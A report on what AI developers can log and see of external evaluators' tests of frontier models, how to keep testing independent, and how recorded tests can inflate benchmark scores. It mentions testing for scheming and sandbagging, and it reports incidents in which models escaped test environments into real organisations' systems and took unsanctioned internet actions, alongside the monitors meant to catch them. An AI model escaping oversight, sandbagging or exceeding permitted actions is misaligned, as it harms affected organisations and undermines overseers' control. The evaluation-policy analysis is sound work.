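# What AI Developers Can See of External Evaluators' Tests, and How to Keep the Testing Independent

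## How outside evaluators reach a frontier model, and what the developer's systems record

An external evaluator is a person or body outside an AI company that tests the company's models or safety practices and reports the results. The tests discussed here are of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Most look for dangerous abilities or tendencies, such as the ability to help someone grow a virus or break into a computer network, or a tendency to deceive the people who oversee the model. Developers use the results when deciding whether to release a model and when defending that decision to governments and customers. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, values outside assessments because they can confirm a developer's safety claims, bring an independent method and add expertise.

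In most of this testing, the evaluator sends questions over the internet to a model running on the developer's computers, so the developer's systems handle every question and answer. The form of access and the terms of the contract determine how much of this the developer keeps and which employees can look at it.

### Who tests, and why the developer keeps the model

A few organisations do much of the external testing of frontier models. METR, a US non-profit, measures how long a task an AI agent can finish on its own. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model works covertly against the people who control it. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, is known for its Virology Capabilities Test, and the security firm Irregular tests models' skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes work with all four and with two government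 bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Other governments take part through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members, including Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

These evaluators rarely receive the model itself. Anyone with a copy of its weights, the numbers set by training, can run it without the developer and remove its safeguards. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives theft of the weights and leaks of design secrets as the main security reasons for limiting access. Even with modest access, an outsider can work out parts of a model's internal architecture from log-probabilities, the scores it assigns to possible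 next words. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) counts nation-states among the likely attackers of a remote evaluation, and few evaluators could defend a copy of the model against one. Evaluators therefore usually send their tests to a model that the developer hosts. This protects the developer's secrets but exposes the evaluator's, so some researchers are looking for ways to protect both, which they call mutual privacy.

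### One request, from key to deletion

Suppose a biosecurity evaluator sends a model one question about a failed virus culture through a developer-hosted API (an interface that lets outsiders send requests to a model on the developer's servers). The details below come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms for API customers in November 2026. A contract for pre-release testing can change these terms.

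The request carries an API key, a secret string that ties it to one account and one bill. On a private pre-release interface, the key alone identifies the evaluator, because the developer issued it to that evaluator. The server also receives the sender's network address, which it needs to return the answer, and it can record the time and length of the request. OpenAI classes account details, usage statistics and billing information as "system data", separate from "customer content", which is the prompts and answers. Staff in billing, support and operations presumably work with system data every day.

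Encryption hides the prompt from anyone intercepting it in transit, but the developer or a contractor has to decrypt it before the model can process it. OpenAI, for example, uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests to its US and EU regional addresses.

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer. This text is generated on the developer's servers, and ordinary customers often see only a summary of it or nothing. OpenAI gave several outside testers the raw version so they could look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly because it has noticed a test. Without this access, the developer has more of the test's results than the evaluator does.

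If a test lets the model use tools, where the tools run affects which files the developer holds. Anthropic's *API and data retention* distinguishes tools that run on the customer's machines, such as its command-line tool, from tools that run on Anthropic's, such as code execution. Files on the evaluator's machine stay there, but the evaluator's software must send a tool's output back in the next request for the model to react to it, so the developer's servers still receive everything the model sees. With hosted code execution, the working files are stored in Anthropic's container, and Anthropic may keep them for up to 30 days.

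Automatic classifiers check the traffic for signs of misuse. By default, OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" for all API use, which may include the prompt, the answer and the classifier's output. Most customers will seldom trigger these classifiers, but a biosecurity evaluator sends the kind of text they are designed to flag. Developers keep flagged text longest, and their staff have the most reason to open it.

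OpenAI stores these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. Uploaded files and material in OpenAI's hosted evaluation tool stay until the customer deletes them, so the tool is a poor place for a secret test set. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days on the six models in its *Covered Models*, which include the current Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. These are the models that people testing for dangerous capabilities most want to reach.

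In *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic tells organisations that previously had no retention that none of its staff can read the stored text by default. A small set of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled path, for example after a classifier has flagged it, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic stores the text because some attacks show up only across many requests. For example, someone may try hundreds of slight variations of one prompt until one works, which can look much like a systematic safety test.

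Anthropic's system automatically deletes the text after 30 days. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, and any text for as long as the law requires. The evaluator cannot observe the deletion, so it has to rely on the contract.

### Five acts that people call "recording"

"Recording the tests" can refer to five separate acts by a developer, and a promise about one of them does not cover the others.

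| Act | What happens | Ordinary API terms | With zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | A system writes an entry for the request | OpenAI logs all API use, and the entry may include the text | The entry leaves out prompts and answers |
| Retaining | The text stays in storage after the answer has gone out | Up to 30 days at OpenAI; at least 30 days for Anthropic's Covered Models | The developer stores no text, apart from the exceptions below |
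| Human reading | An employee opens the stored text | For Covered Models, Anthropic admits approved reviewers only | OpenAI's staff cannot review the text |
| Use in training | The text becomes training data for a later model | OpenAI and Anthropic both require the customer's permission | No change |
| Keeping metadata only | The developer drops the text but keeps who asked, when and how often | The metadata sits beside the text | The metadata remains |

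A developer that promises not to train on customers' data can still log every test question, store it for a month and let a reviewer read it. Software can also check requests without staff reading them. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews an OpenAI system called Private Safety Processing, in which software searches related requests for patterns of misuse and staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI's staff would not see the wording of an evaluator's questions under that system, but they would still learn from the alerts what sort of danger the evaluator was testing for.

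### What zero data retention covers

Zero data retention is a developer's promise not to store the content of a customer's requests and the model's answers. Anthropic promises not to store prompts or responses "at rest" after it returns the answer. The text still passes through the developer's machines in readable form, and the filters still run on it. Customers have to apply for zero data retention, and both companies attach exceptions that matter a good deal to evaluators.

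Some limits on zero data retention depend on the model. Anthropic offers it on its Covered Models only with express authorisation. In November 2026 Anthropic was temporarily offering it to eligible customers for the Fable models, for their own internal business applications, but not for the limited-access Mythos models. OpenAI may withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer on particular models, with written notice, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store content that its classifiers flag and have people review it.

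Other exceptions depend on which function the customer uses. The promise does not cover batch processing, file storage or hosted code execution at Anthropic, or the batch, file, fine-tuning and evaluation functions at OpenAI. Anthropic's API does not block customers with zero data retention from using the excluded functions, so an engineer who submits a thousand test questions as an overnight batch may not notice that Anthropic will store them for 29 days.

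Anthropic makes exceptions to zero data retention for flagged content and legal orders. Even when it doesn't keep the text of a request, it keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner marks as possible child sexual abuse material.

OpenAI says it has given outside assessors zero data retention for pre-release tests "where needed". An evaluator should therefore request zero data retention by name and ask which exceptions apply to the model and functions in the test plan.

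### Six ways to reach a model

The developer-hosted API comes in a public and a private form, and there are four other access modes.

- A public API account gives the evaluator the released model on the same terms as any customer, with the ordinary safeguards and rate limits (caps on how many requests or tokens, the word fragments a model processes, an account may use in a given time).
- A private pre-release API is an interface that the developer opens to chosen evaluators before release. It may lead to an early checkpoint, meaning one saved version from training, or to a version with fewer safeguards.
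- An evaluator-held or government-held copy is a set of the weights on machines that the evaluator or a government agency controls. The test requests need not pass through the developer's servers at all.
- A secure enclave is a hardware-protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator should not be able to read. The developer's model and the evaluator's tests can meet inside it.
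- Embedded work places evaluators inside the company, on company equipment, with access close to an employee's in its fullest form.
- Open weights are weights that the developer has published, so that anyone can download the model and test it in private.

Embedded work is the newest of these at the large developers. OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026 (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research plans to have six people inside OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). The non-profit laboratory Transluce describes a six-week stay for which OpenAI supplies the devices, infrastructure and workspace, and warns that its access is not comparable to an employee's (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

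How deeply an evaluator can look into a model does not depend on whose machine it runs on. Charnock and colleagues call access black-box when the evaluator can only send queries and observe outputs, grey-box when some of the internals are visible, and white-box when the evaluator can inspect everything and retrain the model. They propose three access levels based on this scale, with the EU's Code of Practice in mind. A developer can offer white-box access through its own servers and log every step, while a member of the public with an open-weight model can work at the same depth without being observed.

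### The parts of independence

Whether an evaluation was independent breaks down into several questions, and a single arrangement can do well on one and badly on another.

The evaluator should choose the tests. OpenAI describes its independent assessments as open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods. Transluce can bring some of its own tools and evaluations into the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for further access.

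The evaluator should be able to keep the tests secret, including the questions, the scoring and the danger they test for. Everything a request passes through affects whether that is possible.

An outside evaluator should receive the model whose risk is in question. For a release decision, that means the version the public will get. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only this version is too narrow, because some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before the final checkpoint exists.

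The evaluator should control how long testing lasts and how many tests it runs. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rate limits can also leave an evaluator with too few answers for a statistically sound result.

The evaluator should also be free to report its findings. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require assessors to get its written approval before publishing, and they treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR (2026) let the participating companies approve which non-public information it could disclose. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI may request redactions, and the agreement rules out publishing any results on internal-only models. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*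 (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would allow redaction only for a limited time and only to protect a short list of interests such as security and personal privacy.

An evaluator's financial independence is separate from whether it can keep its tests private. A developer may log every question from an evaluator that takes no money from it, while a paid evaluator can keep its questions private by testing on its own machines. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors regardless of their results; Transluce is accepting no payment for its pilot. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many evaluation groups have close ties to the AI industry through their donors and through people who move between the two. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) adds that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for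 third-party evaluations, overlooks recent employment at a developer and pending job offers from one. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), objects that safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies ran or on assessors that companies picked, and proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators.

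## Deciding what must be hidden, and from whom

Before an evaluator chooses a contract or a form of access, it has to work out what each side needs to learn and what each side wants to keep private. The answer differs by item, since a leaked test question does a different kind of harm from a leaked schedule, and it also depends on who inside the developer would see the item.

### Two lists and where they collide

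Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put the problem in set notation. The model owner M knows a set of information I_M, and the evaluator E knows a set I_E. The two sets may overlap. Each side has a private set, P_M or P_E, which is the part of its own information that it wants to keep from the other. Each side also has a required set, R_M or R_E, which is what it may demand from the other for the evaluation. R_E is therefore drawn from I_M, and R_M from I_E. Two kinds of conflict can arise:

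- P_M ∩ R_E is non-empty when the evaluator needs something that the model owner wants to hide.
- P_E ∩ R_M is non-empty when the model owner needs something that the evaluator wants to hide.

Either one is a privacy problem, and the two together make a mutual privacy problem. (The paper's verbal gloss on the first intersection swaps the parties, but its definitions of the sets give the reading above.)

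"Information" here covers facts, knowledge of what the other party is doing and how, access to models and datasets, and assurances. For example, an evaluator may need assurance that the developer has not logged its tests, and a developer may need assurance that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits.

The developer's private information includes the model's weights, architecture, training methods and data, and the details of its safeguards. Evaluators sometimes need some of this to interpret their results. For example, in 2023 researchers showed GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams in documents. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this would be less impressive if the training data contained many such drawings, which outsiders can't check without access to the data. Other conflicts are easier to resolve. An evaluator needs to know whether it tested the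 same version that the public gets, but the developer may not want to describe that version. The developer could give each version an arbitrary identification number, which would let the evaluator check this without learning anything about the design.

The conflict over the evaluator's secrets is less direct. The developer may not need to see the test questions themselves. It wants to know that the evaluator is staying within bounds and protecting what it has received, and watching the evaluator is a simple way to check. If the evaluator can provide that assurance in another way, P_E ∩ R_M shrinks. Researchers have done little work on this. Bucknall and colleagues reviewed the existing proposals for secure auditing and found that most protected only the developer. One design, for example, requires the model owner to view and approve all the audit code.

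### What the evaluator has to protect

The test questions are the first thing to hide, because a developer that records them could train a later model on them, deliberately or by accident. Benchmark makers already guard against this. The creators of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and did not send their fully private set through the company's API.

Methods and metrics need protection even if no question leaks. Suppose an evaluator measures a safety filter by its true positive rate, the share of dangerous requests that it blocks. A developer that knows this can raise the score by blocking more requests, including harmless ones. A filter that refused every question about biology would score 100% but be useless to biologists. Bucknall and colleagues give a more general version of this example and compare it with how Volkswagen used the published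 emissions test to recognise when a car was being tested.

Some test content is dangerous in itself. A question set that separates models with real virology skill from those without it has to contain some of that knowledge, and the reference answers contain more. In these fields, the evaluator may also be unable to share its findings. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reports that some national security tests need people with security clearances, who may not be free to tell the developer what they found outside a classified setting. This secrecy can reduce safety because it makes problems harder for the developer to fix.

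Evaluators also have to consider whether a test reveals the suspicion behind it. An evaluator who suspects that a model plays down its virology skills when it detects a test might ask paired questions, some disguised and some not. Anyone who reads a few of them can work out the suspicion, and the subject and order of the requests may be enough to reveal it. Hiding the suspicion matters most when it concerns people at the company, for example that someone swapped the model between the test and the release.

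### Why developers want to look

Developers have good reasons to monitor traffic, and an evaluator who treats every log as an attempt to cheat will negotiate badly. Some misuse shows up only across many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* also cites the theft of customers' credentials, which is hard to detect without watching for abnormal use.

An evaluator has already lost a key in this way. METR (2026) reported that in March 2026 one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, and a flaw in the server's AI-written software silently switched off the login. Attackers got in, prompted an agent to reveal its API key, and used about $600,000 worth of credits on publicly available models over three weeks. The traffic did not stand out because METR was used to enormous test runs and spurious error messages. The developer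 had given METR the credits for free, so spending had no natural limit.

METR says it discovered the problem itself and then alerted the developer. The clue was the volume of use, which a developer can see in the metadata without reading any prompts. The theft is therefore a good argument for usage alerts and spending limits, but a weaker one for letting developers read an evaluator's tests.

Developers also worry about the security of confidential material they share with evaluators. In May 2026, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's public systems. Around the same time, a bug in METR's transcript viewer made unpublished evaluation data accessible, including some outputs of sensitive models that METR had put in the database by mistake. An outside researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that the hackers had discovered it. Still, a developer that shares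 an unreleased model has reason to ask how the evaluator stores the model's outputs.

Those answers are valuable to competitors. In distillation, a company trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. An evaluator's key could be more valuable to such a company than an ordinary customer's key, because it may come with high rate limits and access to the model's raw chain of thought.

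Events in mid-2026 gave developers a stronger reason. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations while working in an outside partner's test environment, with the first incident in April. In one test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of 122 runs. AISI's security team began investigating on 28 July.

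After incidents like these, an evaluator can hardly ask to run a model with no safeguards and no monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company's earlier security work had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to cut the test machines off from the internet by default, state the permitted targets in each prompt, and run a monitor over the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If a run goes out of bounds, the monitor must alert a person and end the run.

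The evaluator runs that monitor, so the arrangement can protect the public without showing the developer the tests' content. If a test needs internet access, though, Anthropic wants to work out with the evaluator whether stray runs can be reliably caught and halted, and the evaluator would presumably have to disclose at least the test's scope.

Developers that could see the traffic did not always act on it. Anthropic did not find its April incident until July. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). AISI's own security team spotted the unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. But neither Anthropic nor its partner had noticed that the partner's test machines were online, so a developer may reasonably want a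 second check on an evaluator's monitoring.

Developers are already using automated systems to monitor traffic without having their own staff read it. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic designed with banks and other large companies, customers can keep the stored logs in their own cloud account under their own encryption keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic and send alerts to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. An evaluator could ask for the same terms, but they would be less reassuring to a developer that distrusts the evaluator, because the evaluator would be investigating alerts about its own traffic.

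### The offer of help

A developer may also want to see the tests in order to improve them. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation work later became METR, tested an Anthropic model for dangerous abilities. After reading the final report, Anthropic concluded that it "could have helped ARC be more successful" had it known more about the approach. Getting a model to perform near its limit takes skill in prompting and further training, and Anthropic argued that most of this expertise sits inside AI companies. If the evaluator gets less out of the model than a determined criminal would, the test understates the danger. (Anthropic called the exercise an audit. METR described such early work as informal pilots under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right to publish the findings, in a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*.)

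Bucknall and colleagues accept that the developer often knows best how to test its own model, and that working closely together can make the evaluator less independent. They argue that the developer could provide much of the benefit of close collaboration by giving the evaluator more access and more information about the model. The evaluator might have to rediscover some things the developer already knows, but they think this may be acceptable.

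Anthropic's experience gives their reply some support. Its models at the time were built for prompts in a particular format, which HELM, a test suite from Stanford, did not use. Anthropic says that HELM therefore gave a misleading picture of Claude's performance. A developer can correct such a mistake by publishing the format, without seeing any of the questions. Other faults show up only when an expert reads the transcripts. For those, the evaluator could show the developer a few sample tasks that it is prepared to stop using, or finalize its main results before discussing the method.

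Another objection to secrecy is that nobody else can check the evaluator's work. Bucknall and colleagues find this objection compelling. They suggest that an independent body could accredit evaluators, and that evaluators could be more open about tests in less sensitive fields.

### Several readers inside one company

Most reasons for looking at evaluators' tests apply only to particular staff. Security staff look for stolen keys and escaping agents. Safety staff want to know what the model can do and how to fix it. Training staff have the weakest reason to see a secret test set and could do the most damage to it, because they choose what the next model learns from. Executives need the final result to decide on a release, but not the questions.

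An information barrier is a rule, enforced by access permissions, that stops other teams from seeing what one team learns. METR uses one to protect developers' secrets. As METR describes it, only the researchers working on an evaluation can generate or see an unreleased model's answers, and everyone refers to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". In one of the 2026 incidents, attackers entered the server of a researcher who had no access to sensitive material, so they got only a key to public models. In another, in May, a filing error put sensitive outputs in a database meant for ordinary ones.

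A developer could use the same kind of controls to limit what its own staff can see of an evaluator's tests. It would list the evaluator's account under a codename and let a few named security reviewers open flagged text. Training staff's accounts would have no permission to read the stored text, and the evaluator would receive a copy of the access log.

Anthropic has some of the parts, including the approved reviewers and the access log. It also says it will use the text it retains from its most capable models only for safety purposes, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. That exception is too broad for an evaluator, because adjusting a filter to catch the exact questions in a biosecurity test would count as a safety purpose and would spoil the test.

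Executives are harder to wall off. Banks and brokerages have faced this problem for decades, because their advisers learn of mergers that their traders could profit from. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2012), examined brokerages' barriers and found that at some firms a senior executive might receive one unit's secrets while overseeing another unit that could profit from them, with few if any restrictions. JD Supra's *Good Walls, Better Compliance*, a legal commentary on the findings, calls such executives "above-the-wall".

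An executive who oversees both security and training at an AI company is in the same position. The executive can ask a reviewer for a summary or order a change in permissions, and has power over the careers of the people who would have to refuse. The SEC's examiners also found a lot of informal, undocumented contact between groups that the barriers should have kept apart, and access logs don't record conversations between such groups.

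A barrier works better against executives if someone outside their authority controls part of it, such as an evaluator who holds the encryption keys to the stored text. If the evaluation concerns the executives' conduct, the evaluator should assume they can learn anything their subordinates can see.

### A biosecurity test set, item by item

Suppose the evaluator from the earlier example has a few hundred questions like the one about a failed virus culture and wants to know whether an unreleased model hides its skill. The table shows one reasonable way to divide the material.

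| Item | Who may see it | Harm if others see it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and reference answers | The evaluator, and a government partner if one is involved | Training staff could let them into the training data and spoil later scores; a public leak could help someone build a weapon |
| The model's answers | The evaluator; a named security reviewer if a classifier flags them | Staff could reconstruct the questions from the answers; a leak would spread any dangerous advice in them |
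| Scoring rule and alarm threshold | The evaluator; safety staff once the scores are final | Staff who work on the model could aim for the threshold and leave the danger in place |
| The suspicion that the model hides its skill | The evaluator, until it reports | Training staff could remove the visible signs; executives could narrow the access or prepare a rebuttal |
| Account name, network address and volume of requests | Security staff | Anyone who controls what the account receives could treat the evaluator differently from other users |
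| Tools, internet access and limits of the test | Security and safety staff | Little, if the description does not give away the questions |
| Unfinished results | The evaluator | Executives could press for an early end to the testing |
| Final result | Safety staff and executives, then the public as far as the contract and the hazard allow | A detailed public version could show criminals where the model is most useful |

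The model's answers are the hardest to keep hidden, because the misuse classifiers may send the most sensitive exchanges to a human reviewer. The evaluator can ask the developer to name that reviewer in advance and to choose someone who doesn't work on the model or its filters. It can also ask to receive any alert about its account first, so it can explain the traffic before anyone reads the text.

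## How recorded tests can raise a model's score without improving the model

Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions in some field, and an outside evaluator has a 300-question test of that field. The developer has 150 of the questions in its logs from an earlier round. It trains the next version on those 150 until the model gets 95% of them right, and the training does nothing for the other 150. The new version's score on the full test is

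(150 × 0.95 + 150 × 0.60) / 300 = 0.775.

Anyone who saw only the total of 77.5% would think the model had improved by 17.5 points, but it would still score about 60% on fresh questions. More generally, if a fraction *f* of the questions has leaked and training raises the success rate on them from *p* to *q*, the total rises by *f*(*q* − *p*).

Contamination is the presence of test material in training data. The evaluator in this example could detect it by scoring the two halves separately, if the evaluator had recorded which questions it had sent before.

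### Five routes from a log to a score

The crudest way for a developer to raise the score is to deliberately train the model on the recorded questions. The log usually lacks the evaluator's reference answers, so the developer has to get answers from experts or a stronger model. Some evaluators reveal the answers by putting solved examples in the prompt, or by asking the developer's model to grade a response against the reference. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) identifies published studies that did both and considers this the worst kind of leak.

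A developer can also write new questions that resemble the recorded ones and train the model on them. Twenty logged questions about failed virus cultures would be enough for a contractor to write two thousand more. Someone has to decide to do this, but they may see it as ordinary work on a subject where the model is weak, and the model may really get better at it. A search of the training data for copied test questions would not find the new ones.

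Staff who tune on the metric run the recorded test after each experiment and keep any change that raises the score, such as a different mix of data sources. No test questions enter the training data. The staff use the test deliberately, though they may not think of this as cheating.

A developer can also raise the reported score by choosing among checkpoints, which needs only their test scores. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 60%. On 300 equally hard questions, their scores will vary by chance alone with a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points, and the best of the ten will score about 64% on average. On a 50-question test, the best will average about 71%. A manager who releases the top scorer and quotes its score unintentionally overstates the model's ability.

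In the remaining route, tests enter the training data by accident. A team that builds training data from stored user conversations may include an evaluator's traffic because nobody excluded the account, which can happen even if no one involved knows the evaluator exists.

A developer's promise not to train on customers' data rules out deliberate training on the recorded questions. Depending on its wording, the promise may still allow staff to imitate the questions, tune on them or use them to pick a checkpoint.

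### Leaks by accident

Balloccu and colleagues reviewed 212 papers that had tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 between late November 2022 and early October 2023. Ninety of them had used the ChatGPT website, whose terms, unlike the API's, let OpenAI train on conversations. Their tests exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks, assuming that papers used the whole dataset when they didn't say how much they had used. Users could opt out of training, but the reviewers found no sign that any of the researchers had.

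The review could count what researchers sent but could not establish whether OpenAI trained on any of it. It cites earlier work in which ChatGPT improved after updates on a benchmark it had already seen, but a general improvement in the model could also explain that.

Such material is hard to filter out. Researchers wrap test questions in instructions, shorten them or reword them, so a search for exact copies misses many. With a private test, the developer doesn't have a clean copy to search for. Excluding the evaluator's whole account would be simpler, but the developer has to know which account is the evaluator's.

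An evaluator's staff can expose a test question by trying out a draft in a consumer chat app, even if the evaluator runs its tests through the API, where the developer needs its permission to train on the data. Balloccu and colleagues note that papers rarely report this early stage of writing prompts, so their count leaves it out.

In 2026, a snapshot of Cursor's own codebase got into the training data for the model Grok 4.5 by mistake. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained the model jointly with SpaceXAI. Cursor's *Grok 4.5* reports that the training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor recording how programmers work with AI agents. Cursor also has a private test, CursorBench, which the research group Epoch AI describes as built from real sessions in the editor. Cursor disclosed the mistake and pulled CursorBench from the launch materials, according to Handy AI's *Model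 Drop*. Cursor was well placed to keep the test separate from the training data because it owned the test and was helping to train the model.

Public test questions can leak into training data even if nobody logs the tests. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a widely quoted set of programming tasks that it had released in 2024. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI blames flawed tests and leakage into training data, and examines models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for contamination. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) argues that every coding leaderboard should publish its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the questions. In the 300-question example, that second score would be 60%.

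### What Chatbot Arena data was worth

The best measurements of how much recorded test data can help come from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people type a question, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes. A developer that serves its model to the Arena through its own API can collect every question that visitors ask that model.

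*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed 2 million Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Old prompts were useful because visitors submit some of them again. In a sample of traffic that the AI company Cohere had received, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

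The team, most of whom worked at Cohere, then measured the effect of training on such data. They fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of Arena data in the training mix. GPT-4o judged each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions taken from the Arena. The team also tested each copy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge.

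| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the exam score fell slightly. Some of that gain may be real, since a model that handles Arena visitors' requests better is more useful to them. But people who take the ranking as a measure of general ability will overestimate how much the model improved.

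Singh and colleagues also found that developers could test unreleased versions privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 such versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. To measure how much this could raise a score, they submitted the same small model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models in between.

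LMArena, which runs the Arena, disputes much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the two scores for the identical model are within each other's margins of error. It puts the advantage from private testing at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive. It says any developer may test privately, under a policy public since March 2024. It also objects that ArenaHard has fixed questions and an AI judge, so we can't be certain the doubled win rate would carry over to a ranking made by human voters. LMArena did agree that, when more than ten models were in private testing at once, it would mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

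LMArena is right to criticise the paper's simulation of private testing, because the results depend on how much the versions are assumed to differ. The paper also reports those results inconsistently, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in a summary box and about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. LMArena's main defence is that new questions and votes keep arriving and remove the advantage, but an evaluator with 300 secret questions has no such supply. Its test is much more like ArenaHard than the Arena, so the experiment that LMArena considers unrepresentative is the more relevant one here.

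### The dispute over FrontierMath

A developer that pays for a test may own the questions from the start. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024, and many people assumed that no AI company could see them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of them. Epoch AI did not disclose OpenAI's support for the benchmark until that day. The previous best score was 2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

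The LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed confidentiality agreements to prevent leaks but had not known who was paying. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except for a hold-out set of 50 problems, still in preparation, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's role.

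Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote in a comment on the LessWrong post that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. One of the mathematicians replied that even a written promise would be hard to check, and that people often train on data without noticing. Other commenters worried more about tuning. A developer that holds the problems can score dozens of small experimental models, while one that has to submit a finished model to Epoch AI gets only one score. OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3.

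Epoch AI has since compared OpenAI's models on problems that the company has and problems that it lacks. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems in the hardest group, Tier 4, at least once. Five of those were among the 20 that OpenAI had never received, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports. The results for a later model, in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, point in both directions:

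| Problems | GPT-5.4 Pro where OpenAI has the solutions | GPT-5.4 Pro where Epoch AI holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. These results count against heavy contamination, which would have produced a large gap in OpenAI's favour in both rows, but they cannot rule out a modest amount. A score of 42% on 53 problems has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so inflation of even ten points could go unnoticed. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI also has the text of the held-back problems, though not the solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that a revision in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems.

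Two scores can also differ for reasons other than a leak. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, meaning the software that presents the tasks and handles the model's replies. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. An evaluator who suspects contamination therefore has to keep the set-up the same when comparing old questions with new ones.

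### When the test is about safety

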